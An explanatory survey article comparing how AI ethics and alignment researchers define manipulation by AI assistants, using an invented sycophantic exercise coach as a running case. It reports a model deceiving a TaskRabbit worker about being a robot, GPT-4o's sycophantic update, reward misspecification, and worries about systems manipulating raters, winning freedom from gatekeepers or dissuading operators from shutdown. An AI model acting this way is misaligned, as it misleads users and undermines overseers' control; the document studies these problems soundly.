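# Manipulation by AI assistants in AI ethics and alignment research

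## What AI assistants are, and who studies their influence on users

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer system that talks with people in ordinary language and plans and carries out tasks for them. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second International AI Safety Report. People ask these systems for facts, computer code, and advice about their health, work and relationships, and the advice can change what they believe or do.

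Researchers in AI ethics and AI alignment warn that some of the influence AI assistants have on users may be manipulation. Manipulation usually means influence that seems morally suspect but is neither rational persuasion (influence by relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence) nor coercion (leaving someone no acceptable alternative, for instance by a threat). People disagree about how to define it more precisely, and this disagreement affects most practical judgements about an assistant.

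### The definition of an assistant

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report of more than 200 pages written mostly by people at Google, defines an assistant as an artificial agent that people interact with in natural language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains. The assistant should do this in line with the user's expectations.

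An "agent" here is a system that can perceive its surroundings and act on them, with some independence, in pursuit of a goal. For example, an assistant asked to book a restaurant table for the evening might ask about cuisine and location, look at the user's calendar, search the web, check the options with the user and fill in the booking form. Gabriel and colleagues do not claim that such a system has beliefs or desires. This matters for manipulation because people often judge human manipulators by their intentions. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues were writing partly about future systems. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues could list ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code among existing agents.

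The definition identifies an assistant by its function, roughly what its developers intend it to do, rather than by what it manages to do. A system that fails its user still counts as an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. The definition also contains no moral requirement, so a system can be an assistant without promoting anyone's autonomy or well-being. It therefore doesn't rule out an assistant that manipulates its user.

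### How developers train one

Training starts with text prediction. Developers take a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values (its weights), and feed it text from across the internet. The network estimates which word comes next. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, it estimates whether "door" or "chair" is more likely after "Someone opened the". When the estimate is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights. After weeks or months, the developers have a base model, which gives a probability for each possible next word. Software can use those probabilities to produce text one word at a time. A base model imitates the text it learned from, good or bad, and has not yet been trained to be helpful.

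Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it further, partly on examples of good conversations and partly on human ratings. They usually train on ratings with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's replies, often by choosing the better of two, and developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model, which scores a conversation by estimating how well people would rate it. The assistant then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. The preferences of a fairly small group of raters therefore shape the answers that other users receive.

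Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward. Some developers have a model judge replies against a written set of rules, called a "constitution". Bengio and colleagues describe rewards for mathematics and programming that depend on whether the answer is verifiably correct. Advice about a sore knee can rarely be checked this way, so people, or models that stand in for them, presumably still judge whether a reply is good.

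Companies can also take ratings from the public. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation of a failed update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that its changes had weakened the influence of the main signal.

In every version of the method, the assistant learns what scores well, and the score only approximates what the designers want. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a reward model meant to penalise hate speech. It may learn that words for social groups usually signal hate speech, and an assistant can then be rewarded for hateful text that avoids those words. Alignment researchers use the term misspecification for a gap between what designers want and what their data, reward or training process teaches. A rater who enjoys agreement may create a similar gap. *Position* (2026),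 an argument for optimising language models for users' well-being, states that if ratings reward affirmation, models become more likely to echo users' beliefs and encourage risky actions, because such replies do well in short evaluations.

### Sycophancy, deception and persuasion

Sycophancy, in an assistant, is the tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user when this is not warranted. For example, praise for solving 5 + 5 may suit a child but would look sycophantic if given to a mathematics professor (*Sycophantic Praise*, 2026). Validating a correct claim is helpful rather than sycophantic, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out, and warmth and politeness do not count on their own under the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026). Identifying sycophancy therefore requires some knowledge of the facts, and often of the user, because the tone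 of a reply is not enough.

Deception means causing false beliefs, though accounts differ on whether the deceiver must intend this. Gabriel and colleagues recount the best-known AI example, which comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release. Testers had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said that it was not and that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had given it some hints, so the episode is weak evidence of what the model would have done unaided. Deception does not require a false statement. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, imagines a politician whose plan raises taxes for everyone, but who announces that some people may have to pay more.

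Persuasion, the broadest of the three ideas, is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. An assistant uses rational persuasion when it gets a user to take up exercise by explaining how it improves cardiovascular health. Gabriel and colleagues consider this generally unproblematic because it respects the user's capacity to reason. But they allow that good reasons can still lead to harm, and that people may have a right to work through some choices, such as whether to become a parent, without an assistant arguing for either side.

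These categories overlap. Unwarranted praise can leave someone with a false belief about their own work, and on some accounts that is enough to make the praise deceptive. Philosophers have disagreed about whether deception is a kind of manipulation or the reverse, and Gabriel and colleagues leave the question open.

### The two research groups

Philosophers and social scientists who study the ethics of AI assistants ask what assistants, and the companies that develop them, owe to users and society. They usually focus on respect, well-being and power. In their chapter on influence, Gabriel and colleagues name harm, autonomy and dignity as the central considerations, and they hold that manipulation can be wrong because it fails to respect a person's autonomy, regardless of any injury that follows. Concerns about power arise from the relationship between the user and the developer. Iason Gabriel,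 who works on ethics at Google DeepMind, explained to Hendrix (2024), in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, that users who treat an assistant as a person may confide in it and become attached to it, and that in doing so they place a great deal of trust in the company that built it.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and studies how training causes them to fail. Its usual concerns are misdirected objectives and the loss of human control. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) wrote about systems that act only by producing text. They worried that a designer's mistake in the data or the reward could produce manipulative language that nobody had asked for. They were particularly concerned that a system might influence the person rating it to get better ratings, or persuade a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom,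 such as access to the internet. Both examples involve people who are supposed to be supervising the system, whereas an ethicist would more often start from an ordinary customer.

Two recent studies suggest that the groups are very separate, although both compare "AI safety", which includes alignment research among other things, with an "AI ethics" that is largely about fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations between authors stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The divide looked less stark when they sorted papers by keywords, which classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as mixed.

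In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) placed 95.4% of the papers they classified, from a collection of 3,555, in a category they call disengagement. Papers in this category, whether on AI safety or AI ethics, neither discuss the other field's positions in any depth nor combine its concerns with their own. The figure may make the divide look worse than it is, because a paper on noisy sensor data, for example, has little reason to discuss ethics. The study also found that the fields meet most directly over value alignment, which concerns what values AI systems should follow and how to instil them. Still, the division appears in the study's lists of risks, which place sycophancy under safety and emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics, though a single user could easily encounter both.

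The overlap is much greater on manipulation by assistants than one would expect from those percentages. Gabriel and Laura Weidinger co-wrote the 2021 alignment paper, which proposed a definition of manipulation for language agents. The paper's lead author, Zachary Kenton, and the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna later co-wrote the 2024 ethics report, and both worked on its safety chapter. The report's chapter on influence cites the 2021 paper for the claim that a misspecified objective can cause manipulation, and the 2021 paper relies heavily on the philosopher Robert Noggle's work. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who also co-wrote the report, gave Hendrix an example that an alignment researcher might have chosen. A user asks for a quiet restaurant, and the assistant makes 50 fake reservations there to keep the other tables empty. Vallor was interested in the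 harm to the restaurant and its other customers.

Both publications came out of DeepMind, so the shared names may show only that colleagues in one company work together. Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, contributed to neither, so his view is more independent evidence. He writes that near-term worries about misuse and long-term worries about catastrophe "overlap and blend together" in the area of deception and manipulation. His examples range from political messages to a future system that dissuades its operators from shutting it down.

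### The case of the exercise coach

Gabriel and colleagues illustrate manipulation with a fitness assistant whose developers train it to maximise engagement. It might withhold information about the risks of excessive exercise, or exploit a user's worries about their body with a message about being "date ready", and the user ends up injured. Most people would readily call that manipulation. From here on, this report uses an invented variation that is less clear-cut.

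A company offers an AI exercise coach that helps people plan their workouts. The company trains the coach on users' thumbs-up ratings and on how much time they spend with it. An injured user describes a plan to keep exercising despite the injury, and the coach praises the plan. The coach says nothing false about the injury, but it doesn't mention that exercising might make the injury worse.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its April update had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and that the model was not only flattering users but also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this, and began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

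Someone judging whether the coach manipulates its user first needs a definition of manipulation, and existing definitions differ on whether the influence must be hidden, intended or harmful. The coach's praise looks like sycophancy, which may be a form of manipulation or a separate fault. One reply proves little, so they also need to measure how often the coach responds this way and whether users train differently as a result. If there is a pattern, the cause could be the ratings, the decision to reward time spent, or the business model behind that decision, and a remedy for the wrong cause will probably fail. Company policies and laws may already prohibit what the coach does, or their wording may not cover it.

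People who agree on all of this could still disagree about what makes the influence illegitimate. One might object that the coach shows the user too little respect, another that the user is likely to get hurt, and a third that the system optimizes a score nobody wanted for its own sake. Whether ethicists raise the first two objections and alignment researchers the third, or each field is itself divided, depends on how researchers define manipulation.

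## Choosing a definition: accounts from AI ethics

Medical ethicists have usually sorted influence into rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes manipulation in this scheme as everything between the other two. An assessor could apply this definition to an AI assistant right away, but it is too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview influences the interviewer without arguing or threatening, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

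Philosophers have therefore looked for something that manipulative influences share and innocent ones lack. They test each proposed definition against examples, and it does badly if it counts harmless influence as manipulation (a false positive) or misses clear manipulation (a false negative). Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks a definition meant for designers may also have to be practical and have acceptable consequences, but his *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) leaves open how far these considerations should outweigh accuracy. Most of these accounts try not to settle by definition the separate question of whether and why manipulation is wrong.

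### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an especially influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence. On this definition, manipulating someone means influencing their decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

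The account starts from the experience of people who discover that someone has manipulated them. They feel played, because they realise that they didn't understand their own motives when they chose. Someone who gives in to a threat may be furious, but they knew about the threat all along. The account also makes some everyday cases easy to classify. Nutrition labels don't manipulate shoppers, because they influence them openly and help them think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, so that people take more of it without noticing why, plausibly manipulates them, although Susser and colleagues allow that the benefit may justify it. On this account, deception is one kind of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly.

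Critics object that manipulation can work on people who see what is happening. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing. He points out that buyers may know what the agent is doing and still be manipulated. Some companies make a subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up, and those customers are often aware of the tactic. Klenk's earlier paper, *(Online) Manipulation*, adds a case from Moti Gorin, in which a worker drinks in front of a rival who is recovering from alcoholism, hoping that the rival will relapse and miss out on a promotion. The tactic works even though the worker is open about this aim.

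Susser and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They suspect that overt guilt-tripping or temptation is usually a failed attempt at covert influence. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other factor in their decision. On this view, someone who often tempts others openly may be manipulative but hasn't manipulated anyone who recognized the attempt.

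Klenk replies that this makes manipulation depend on the victim. Under the definition, a salesman who plays on a car buyer's pride is no longer manipulating them once they notice. Klenk also worries that a government that accepts the definition may teach the public to spot tricks when it should be regulating the people who use them. His first objection seems too strong, because Susser and colleagues can still say that the salesman attempted to manipulate the buyer. The subscription is harder for them to explain, because the company doesn't need to hide anything, and a customer who understands the design completely may still pay for another year.

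Other philosophers have suggested that manipulators hide the intention behind their influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) gives a counterexample in which a teenager nags for a new phone and the parents know exactly what the teenager wants.

Klenk also argues that the account has false positives, because many ordinary decisions arise from mental processes that people aren't conscious of, and nobody minds. This is a stronger objection to the slogan "hidden influence" than to the full definition, which also requires intention and exploitation. But an assessor of an AI assistant still needs to know what has to be hidden. It could be the aim, the psychological mechanism, or the fact that a machine wrote the message. If it is the last of these, any unlabelled AI text that influences someone would count as manipulative,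 even a reminder to water the plants, which is implausible.

### Bypassing or countering reason

Another approach is to classify influence by its effect on a person's reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) summarises Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between two kinds. Reason-bypassing influence operates outside a person's awareness and rational evaluation. Reason-countering influence triggers emotions or desires that the person is conscious of, even if these contradict their considered judgement.

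Subliminal advertising is the standard example of bypassing reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have wildly exaggerated its power, but if a flashed message to drink Coke did change behaviour without any thought on the viewer's part, it would clearly be manipulation. Few real tactics bypass reason so completely. Defining manipulation as countering reason covers more real tactics, such as an AI-written appeal that shames someone into giving money they had good reason to keep.

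Klenk's main counterexample is testimony. A traveller asks a local the way to the station and follows the answer without deliberating about whether to believe it, yet the local hasn't manipulated the traveller. This matters for AI assistants because users often have little choice but to take their answers on trust. However, the objection relies on reading "bypassing rationality" as bypassing conscious deliberation, which Klenk does for simplicity. It can be reasonable to believe a credible source without deliberating, so a defender of the bypassing view could say that an influence bypasses reason only if it gets people to trust a source that doesn't deserve it.

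That reply requires the assessor to have a theory of when trust is reasonable. Emotions raise the same difficulty. Graphic warnings about smoking, an example the encyclopedia credits to Blumenthal-Barby, may frighten people without telling them anything new, yet they don't seem obviously manipulative. One can say they aren't manipulative because fear is a rational response to a real danger, but then one needs a way to tell fitting appeals to emotion from unfitting ones, which is roughly what the definition was supposed to provide.

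The account also seems to miss some manipulation. For example, a teenager who starts smoking because their friends would otherwise drop them may have judged the consequences accurately. Massimo Renzo, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, thinks manipulators typically use a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. On his view, manipulators intentionally interfere with the person's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person fails to do what they have reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. This fits deception well, because a deceived person often reasons soundly from a false premise. But it is unclear which reasons count. An injured user has a reason to rest but may also have reasons to train, and someone has to decide which the exercise coach is interfering with.

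### Trickery and mistakes

Robert Noggle's account is closer to the ordinary idea of a trickster. In 1996 he proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A person's attention falls short if they dwell on something that matters less to the choice they face. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello, who ends up with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and murderous jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a paper critical of the account, still credits it with explaining many standard cases and avoiding counterexamples that refuted competing accounts.

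Philosophers who favor the account disagree about whose ideals matter. In Noggle's original version, the test is whether the influencer regards the belief or emotion as faulty, while for others it is whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. The two tests can give different results when somebody sincerely passes on bad advice. A trainer who honestly tells a client that running cures knee injuries isn't manipulating the client by the first test, but might be by the second. The first test is hard to apply to AI systems, because it isn't clear that an assistant regards anything as faulty.

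Nagging and emotional blackmail are difficult for the account because they seem to involve no trick. A friend who threatens to sulk unless you come to a party may be telling the truth. In 2020 Noggle redefined manipulation as an attempt to induce a mistake, mainly to deal with this kind of pressure. His 2025 statement of the view counts akrasia, or acting against your own better judgement, as one kind of mistake. On this view, the friend's threat manipulates you if it gets you to the party even though you still think it would be better to stay at home. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this will convince people. One reason for doubt is that giving in can be sensible. A parent who buys a nagging child a phone in return for a quiet month may have judged correctly, and the nagging still looks manipulative.

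Klenk raises a different objection, which matters more for software. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares the results. Some tools then install the winning version automatically. That version may contain a design that pushes people into purchases they would otherwise avoid, even though the person who set up the test only wanted more sales and wasn't trying to trick anyone. If manipulation requires an intention to cause a mistake, this isn't manipulation. And if AI systems have no intentions, nothing they do by themselves is manipulation either.

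Some philosophers would respond by denying that the test manipulates, and others say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. Marcia Baron weakens the requirement. She thinks manipulation can combine the aim of getting someone to do what one wants with recklessness about how one does it, and that the manipulator need not be aware of having this aim. The encyclopedia similarly suggests that an algorithm might be manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it. Something close to Noggle's account would then cover the A/B test, but the assessor would be investigating how careful the company was rather than whether there was trickery.

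### Pressure

On another view, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in 1986. A doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

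Defining manipulation as pressure covers nagging, emotional blackmail and subscriptions that are slow and irritating to cancel. It doesn't cover Iago, who manipulates Othello mostly by changing what he believes, so most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. The definition also seems too broad. A hotel that charges guests for cancelling late pressures them to turn up, but few would call the charge manipulative if the hotel announced it clearly. Joel Rudinow's 1978 version deals with such cases by counting pressure as manipulation only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness in the target.

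Alignment researchers have defined manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but Klenk objects that a list doesn't explain what its items have in common. According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen goes further in a 2025 book and argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation. On his view, influences resemble clear cases of manipulation more or less closely, depending on features such as how far they exploit psychological weaknesses and how transparent they are, and there is no sharp boundary.

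### Indifference to revealing reasons

Klenk thinks there is a common factor after all, and that it lies in something manipulators fail to care about. The definition in *(Online) Manipulation* has two clauses. Someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if

- they aim to get the person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- they disregard whether the method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

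A manipulator may care whether there are good reasons for the behavior they want. A parent who promises a toddler a sticker for going to bed may know excellent reasons for an early night, but chooses the sticker because it works, not because it shows the toddler any of those reasons.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, extends the view to software by replacing intentions with functions. A subscription page that is hard to navigate has the function of keeping customers, and this function explains its design whether or not any particular employee intended it. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of holding people's attention, and it selects videos without regard to whether they give the viewer any reason to watch. The winning page in an automated A/B test counts as manipulative in the same way, as does the smell of cookies. A local who gives directions to inform the traveller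 isn't indifferent, so the account doesn't count testimony as manipulative. The account gets all of Klenk's own examples right, which is unsurprising because he chose them partly to show what was wrong with the other accounts.

Klenk's definition does less well with examples he didn't design for it. Gorin imagines a politician who gives voters sound arguments, but only because she expects sound arguments to win the election. Klenk accepts that she acts manipulatively, even though the voters receive exactly what a sincere politician would have given them. His definition covers manipulative action but leaves open what it is to be manipulated, so he need not say that the voters were manipulated. Still, an AI assistant could easily be in the politician's position. If accurate answers earn higher scores in training, the assistant may give them for that reason.

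Klenk acknowledges the risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good systems from bad ones. He suggests that an assessor estimate what the system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user, and compare that with what it did produce. A difference is a sign of indifference. This test would help in practice, but it doesn't match the definition. The politician is manipulative under the definition, but she would pass the test, since a sincere candidate might have given the same speech. An assessor would have to choose between the two, and the test looks like the better guide to whether a user has grounds for complaint.

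Harmless charm and entertainment raise a similar problem. A host tells a nervous guest jokes chosen because they help guests relax. A film composer adds low strings to frighten the audience. Neither seems to be trying to reveal reasons, so both appear to be manipulators on Klenk's account. Klenk does accept that people often have good reasons for unreflective feelings, so a joke that the host tells because it is funny may reveal a reason to laugh. On this reading, some entertainment isn't manipulative, but a recorded laughter track still is, because producers add it to make audiences laugh even at weak jokes.

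The other reply is to accept the result. *(Online) Manipulation* treats manipulation as a morally neutral concept. Klenk says that parents and officials who nudge people for their own good can be manipulators, that manipulation is probably often permissible, and that even coercion may be a form of it. This is consistent, but it weakens his case against the other accounts. He rejects the "everything in between" definition partly because it would include dressing up for an interview, but his own account seems to include that too, since an applicant who wears a suit because suits impress interviewers looks just as indifferent to revealing reasons. His 2024 paper also introduces manipulation as a morally dubious form of influence, which is hard to reconcile with counting stickers for toddlers as manipulation. If the word covers these cases, showing that an assistant manipulates its users doesn't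 yet show that anyone should object.

### Two definitions written for AI

Gabriel and colleagues don't adopt any one of these accounts. Their chapter on influence, which Klenk co-wrote, distinguishes five modes: rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. The victim can still end up better off, as when someone dying of thirst in the desert buys water at an outrageous price. The chapter's digital example is an online casino that uses signs of gambling addiction to decide which players get a "free bet" just as they are about to leave.

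In the chapter, manipulation refers to strategies that, at least typically, bypass a person's rational capabilities. They may do so by misrepresenting information or by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts. Gabriel and colleagues are especially worried about an assistant doing this in ways that the user can't see and that predictably benefit the system, its designers or a third party. But in a footnote citing Klenk's objections, they describe covertness as a common or particularly noticeable aspect of manipulation that is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They also choose definitions that don't make manipulation automatically wrong.

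Since real cases often resist sorting, the chapter offers six features to examine. An assessor considers

- the influencer's intent, including indifference to the person's interests
- whether the influence succeeded, or was likely to
- how opaque it was, and whether the user could reasonably be expected to know about it
- any threats, and the balance of power behind them
- who benefited and who was harmed
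- the relationship, and what people expect within it.

The first item describes indifference to the user's interests, whereas Klenk means indifference to revealing reasons. A coach devoted to a user's health could still frighten them into resting without giving a reason, and would then be indifferent only in Klenk's sense.

These features bear on the three considerations that Gabriel and colleagues treat as central. Harm is a setback to someone's legitimate interests, autonomy is the capacity to direct one's own life, and dignity is the worth that all people have equally. The company behind the invented exercise coach gains ratings and time while the user risks injury, which raises a concern about harm. The user probably can't see why the coach praises plans so readily, which bears on autonomy. If the company treats users merely as a source of engagement, that is a problem for dignity. The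 coach makes no threats, but expectations also count against it, because people expect a human trainer to mention an obvious risk.

The list doesn't weight its six features, so two assessors could agree about all of them and still disagree about whether the coach is manipulative. That is a limitation for anyone who has to write a rule. But the assessors would know what they disagreed about, and could say what was wrong with the coach's behaviour even if they never agreed to call it manipulation.

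El-Sayed and colleagues wanted a definition that was easier to apply. In a paper that shares several authors with the chapter, they call a system's text output manipulative if it meets three conditions. First, the system must generate the output and communicate it to users in a manner likely to convince them to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Second, it must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Third, it must do so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of users' decision-making. Rationally persuasive outputs meet the first condition but rely on facts and reasons.

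Susser co-wrote the paper, which quotes the 2019 definition, but the new definition requires neither intention nor covertness. This makes it much easier to apply to a machine. The word "likely" means that an output can be manipulative even if the user ignores it, and "reinforce" means that an assistant can manipulate someone into keeping a plan they already had. The third part should exclude many harmless appeals to mental shortcuts, such as putting the most useful search result first. Most of the difficulty is also in this part, because someone still has to say what degrades a decision. The bypassing account has the same problem.

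El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm results from what a person comes to believe or do. Process harm comes from how the system influenced them, when that influence damages their autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. In their scheme, manipulation always involves some process harm and rational persuasion involves none, but both can lead to outcome harm. For example, an assistant might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

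They recommend more work on process harm, partly because outcomes vary from user to user (counting calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight) and can have many causes besides the assistant. Companies also already have policies about outcomes such as self-harm. According to the paper, people agree more widely that manipulation is a harmful process than they do about which outcomes are bad. The paper also argues that long, two-way conversations allow subtle manipulation, and that people who can't choose well are more likely to end up with bad outcomes. The last point is plausible, but it is a causal claim that the paper doesn't measure. The division may also be too simple, because if people have a right to make some choices without an assistant's arguments, as Gabriel and colleagues allow, good arguments can wrong someone even when nothing bad follows.

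### The evidence each account requires

An assessor would look for different things under each account. The table applies the accounts to the exercise coach, which praised an injured user's plan to keep training and did not mention the risk.

| Account | What the assessor must find | The exercise coach |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Someone intended the influence, the user couldn't easily notice it, and it exploited a weakness | The user probably can't tell why the coach praises them, but perhaps nobody intended it |
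| Bypassing or countering reason | The praise moved the user without their judgement, or against it | Yes, if the user knew that rest was wiser and the praise won out; otherwise unclear |
| Trickery or mistake | A false belief, misdirected attention or weak-willed choice, and an attempt to cause it | The user may overlook the injury, but an attempt is hard to show |
| Pressure | A cost for not going along, which falls short of coercion | None, unless the coach also nags or sulks when the user rests |
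| Indifference | The coach praises because praise works, not because it reveals reasons | Probably yes, if ratings and time spent explain the praise |
| El-Sayed and colleagues' definition | The reply is likely to reinforce the plan, by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, and to make the decision worse | Probably yes, if leaving out the risk misrepresents the plan |

An assessor can settle only part of this from a transcript. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. To apply the hidden-influence or trickery account, the assessor would want the company's internal messages about why it rewarded ratings and time. To find a mistake, they would need medical facts about the injury and some idea of what the user believed after reading the reply. The indifference account requires evidence about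 training, such as whether the praise becomes rarer when the developers remove the reward for time spent.

El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is probably the best starting point for an outside assessor, who may have little more than the coach's replies and some knowledge of sports injuries. Klenk's account is more useful to someone inside the company, but so many innocent influences satisfy it that a positive result is better treated as a reason to investigate further than as proof of manipulation.

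The two definitions would probably give different results if the company changed the coach to tell the user clearly that training could make the injury worse, and then praise their determination, because users rate praise highly. Under Klenk's definition, the praise is still manipulative, since it is still there because it works. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, it may well not be, because the user now has the fact they were missing, and the assessor would have to show that the praise is likely to make them discount it.

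## Choosing a definition: accounts from alignment research

A company that makes an AI exercise coach can look up what the coach was rewarded for in training, and alignment researchers have based their definitions of manipulation on this kind of information. Kenton and colleagues' 2021 definition for language agents took the psychology from philosophers but added a condition about the system's reward.

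### The 2021 definition of manipulation

On their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if

- a person registers something from the agent
- the person responds in a way that benefits the agent, and
- the response happens because the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, because the person adopted a faulty mental state, or because the person faces a cost from the agent for not doing what it says.

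The three possible causes come from the philosophical accounts of bypassing, trickery and pressure, and any one of them is enough. Kenton and colleagues give examples such as an agent that flatters someone into a choice, makes them doubt their own judgement so that they rely on its advice, or threatens to stop talking to them. They add that context matters, since playing on a person's fears may not be manipulative if what the person wants to do is dangerous.

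Because the 2021 definition requires a response, it only covers manipulation that works. If the injured user reads the coach's praise and rests anyway, the coach hasn't manipulated them under this definition, although it may have under El-Sayed and colleagues'. So someone who has only the transcript can't apply the 2021 definition, because they also need to know what the user did and why.

Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring "benefit" by the training objective, not the system's well-being, so that a response benefits the agent if it means higher reward or lower loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). They include the benefit condition to separate manipulation from error. Errors have many causes, including chance, and developers probably can't eliminate them all. But developers choose the objective, so they can change what the system gains from. They can also usually look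 up the reward, whereas biologists have to infer what benefits an animal from its evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure. It's also often unclear what a human manipulator gains.

A coach whose weights no longer change gets no reward from its current user, so the condition presumably means that training would have rewarded this kind of response. Kenton and colleagues also allow a second reading, in which the benefit is relative to whatever goal the agent seems to pursue in situations unlike its training. An assessor could no longer look that goal up and would have to infer it from behaviour.

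The training objective may also be a poor guide to whether a model is manipulating someone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet. Its loss falls when it predicts that text well, regardless of what a later user does. If such a model guilt-trips someone, their response may not benefit the model. The 2021 definition would then class the guilt trip as an error, which seems wrong from the point of view of the person who feels guilty.

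The definition doesn't require intent. Kenton and colleagues say that nobody knows how to express mathematically what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and that asking the system wouldn't help, because we wouldn't know whether to trust its answer. They also take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. They want developers to notice it so they can reduce it where appropriate.

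### Deception as a kind of signal

Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception comes from Searcy and Nowicki's 2005 work on the evolution of animal communication. An animal's signal is deceptive if a receiver registers it and responds in a way that benefits the signaller, and the response would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was true, but X is false. For example, a bird might give an alarm call when there is no hawk and eat the food that the others leave behind. The bird deceives the others even if it has no idea what they believe. Biologists call this functional deception, as opposed to intentional deception.

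Kenton and colleagues' 2021 definition differs from Searcy and Nowicki's only in counting a withheld signal as a possible deception. Searcy and Nowicki left out withheld signals because silence seems deceptive mostly between animals that cooperate, and rivals or potential mates often don't cooperate. Kenton and colleagues included withheld signals because people want AI systems to cooperate with them.

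Under this definition, the exercise coach's silence about the injury is deceptive if the user takes it to mean that the plan is safe, even though the coach said nothing false. Training would make sense if the plan were safe, but it isn't, and the user's satisfaction raises the coach's score. White lies are deceptive too, since the definition applies whether or not the receiver is better off.

### The dispute over breadth

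Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of manipulation may be too broad. It can include graphic smoking warnings, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that work by briefly creating a false belief. The benefit condition probably excludes few of these for an assistant trained on ratings, because people give high ratings to stories they enjoy. Some cases may no longer count as manipulation if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment.

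Klenk objects to either-or definitions in general and names this one as an example. If one of the alternatives covers innocent influence, the whole definition does too. He allows that one could treat the alternatives as typical features of manipulation, none of which is sufficient alone, but he thinks other problems would remain. One is that designers could no longer tell what to fix from the word "manipulation". A disclaimer may help against hidden influence but do nothing about influence that bypasses reason, and both would count as manipulation. Another is that regulators and ethicists usually want a uniform response to manipulation, which is hard to achieve if different cases qualify for different reasons.

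Kenton and colleagues had already answered this point before Klenk wrote. They said that, from a safety or security point of view, they would rather know about all of these behaviours, including those that may help people.

The objection about remedies seems fairly easy to answer, because the definition already lists the three causes separately and an assessor can record which one they found. Klenk's point about uniform responses isn't decisive either. If a guilt trip and a lie are wrong for different reasons, they may need different responses however one defines manipulation.

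The definition's breadth is a more serious problem, and how serious depends on what people do with a positive result. The safety reply works if a developer only logs the conversation for someone to read, since a false alarm then wastes a few minutes. It doesn't work if the developer trains the assistant to avoid everything the definition covers, because users may end up with an assistant that can't tell a ghost story.

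### Incentives

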